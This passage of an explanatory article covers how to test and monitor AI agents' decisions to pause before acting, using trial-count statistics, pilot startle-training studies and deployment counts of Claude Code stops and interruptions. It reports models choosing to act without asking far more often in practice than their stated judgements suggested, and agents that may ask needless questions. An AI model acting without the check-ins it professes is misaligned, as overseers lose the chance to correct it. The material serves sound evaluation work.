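Testers have to give the agent these cases while it runs simulated servers, because asking it what it would do is a poor substitute. When Pochampally showed models a proposed action, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user first in 47.5% of cases, but when it was given the same situations as tasks to carry out, it asked in 4.2%. All ten models asked less when they had to act. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a tester who relied on the models' judgements would have expected far more caution than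 they showed when acting.

### How many trials are enough

An agent may pass every trial because it is reliable or because the tester ran too few. Suppose it truly fails 1% of the time. It then gets through one trial without failing with probability 0.99, and through 300 independent trials with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To find the highest failure rate p that is still consistent with a perfect record at 95% confidence, the tester solves

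(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p of about 1%. No failures in 300 trials therefore leaves open a true failure rate of up to about 1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The tester also needs enough trials of each kind of case. If the tester splits 300 trials equally among all eight kinds, each kind gets about 37, and even with no failures in those 37, the failure rate for that kind could be as high as about 8%. To show that the failure rate is below about 1% for every kind, the tester needs 2,400 trials without a failure.

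These figures assume that the trials are independent. If the tester takes 30 past incidents and rewords each one ten times, an agent that misunderstands an incident may fail all ten versions. In the worst case, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30 independent trials, and the limit is nearly 10%.

The arithmetic also applies only to cases like those in the test. If none of the 300 trials included a double charge, a perfect record provides no evidence of how the agent would handle one.

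### Why tests need surprises

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015) describes a study by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) that tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies appeared as they did in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in ways they had not practised.

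The emergencies were a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure during takeoff. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*, pilots also took longer to respond when the event surprised them. In both the familiar and unfamiliar versions, the second pilot acted only when asked. A normal crew might have coped better, but this doesn't explain why the unfamiliar versions were harder.

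The pilots knew the right response but had trouble recognising when to use it. Geven said that drills don't let pilots practise recognising an emergency in its many forms. Fire commanders depend on the same skill.

An agent that always sees the same error message in testing could learn to recognise the message instead of the failure. The tester should present one faulty update in several ways, for example as failed payments, a growing queue or a rush of customer complaints, and should hide some of these versions from the developers until the final test. The tests should also include updates where nothing goes wrong, so the agent can't assume every test contains an emergency.

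### What happened when pilots learned to pause

Surprise makes thinking harder, so several training programmes teach pilots a short routine for regaining their composure. *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) tested one such routine on 24 airline pilots in a simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. Twelve learned four steps with the initials COOL: calm down by taking a deep breath, observe the instruments and call out the readings, outline what the problem might be, and lead by making a plan and carrying it out. The other 12 practised the same emergencies without the routine.

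Each pilot then faced four new problems, including a wing flap that stuck and cargo that slid towards the tail just after takeoff. The researchers scored each pilot by how many criteria they met.

| | Taught the routine | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate responses that kept the aircraft under control | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| Diagnosis of the problem | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Later decisions about how to fly and land safely | 59.6% | 34.4% |

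The pilots who had learned the routine made better decisions later, but their first responses were worse. Both differences were statistically significant. Averaging the three rows gives 55% for one group and 54% for the other, so judged by a single score, the routine would seem to have made almost no difference.

The researchers had told the pilots to get the aircraft under control before starting the routine, and all of them had agreed. But when the sliding cargo forced the nose up, five of the eight pilots with usable recordings started calling out their instruments before regaining control. One took a deep breath and read out the aircraft's steepening angle during a stall.

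The pilots may have been unusually keen to use a routine they had learned that day and knew the researchers were testing. Landman and colleagues suggest adding a reminder to fly the aircraft as the first step. A later study, *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck*, tested this with 25 airline pilots, using a shorter routine called Aviate, Breathe, Check. The routine had no significant effect on how well they flew. After sudden upsets, they used it more often than the earlier group had used COOL.

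An agent's rule should enforce the order of the steps. The pilots knew that control came first, but many still started the routine too early. The payment company can prevent a similar mistake by having its software block the agent from using the diagnostic tools until the update has halted. Testers should also score the first response separately from the decision that follows the pause.

### Counting pauses in live use

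After a company deploys an agent, it can count how often the agent stops and how often people stop it. The largest published count is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines how people used the coding agent Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the exact rates matter less than what a company can learn from such counts.

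Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Experienced users interrupted in about 9%, although they were more likely to let the agent work without approving each action. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

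Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions by cause. Of the stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval before an action. Of the interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

These counts don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments, as Anthropic acknowledges. The agent may have asked unnecessary questions. An interruption doesn't prove the agent should have paused, since 7% of interruptions came from users who already had enough help to continue alone. A low interruption rate could mean the agent rarely goes wrong or that its users aren't watching.

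Of the four outcomes, acting when the agent should have paused is the hardest to find in such records, because nothing marks the moment. A company that reviews only the agent's questions will find the needless ones and conclude that the agent asks too much. The company should also review a random sample of turns in which the agent didn't pause and nobody interrupted. If an engineer checks 300 of these and finds none where the agent should have paused, the true share of such mistakes is probably below about 1%. The engineer has to judge each turn by what the agent knew at the time.
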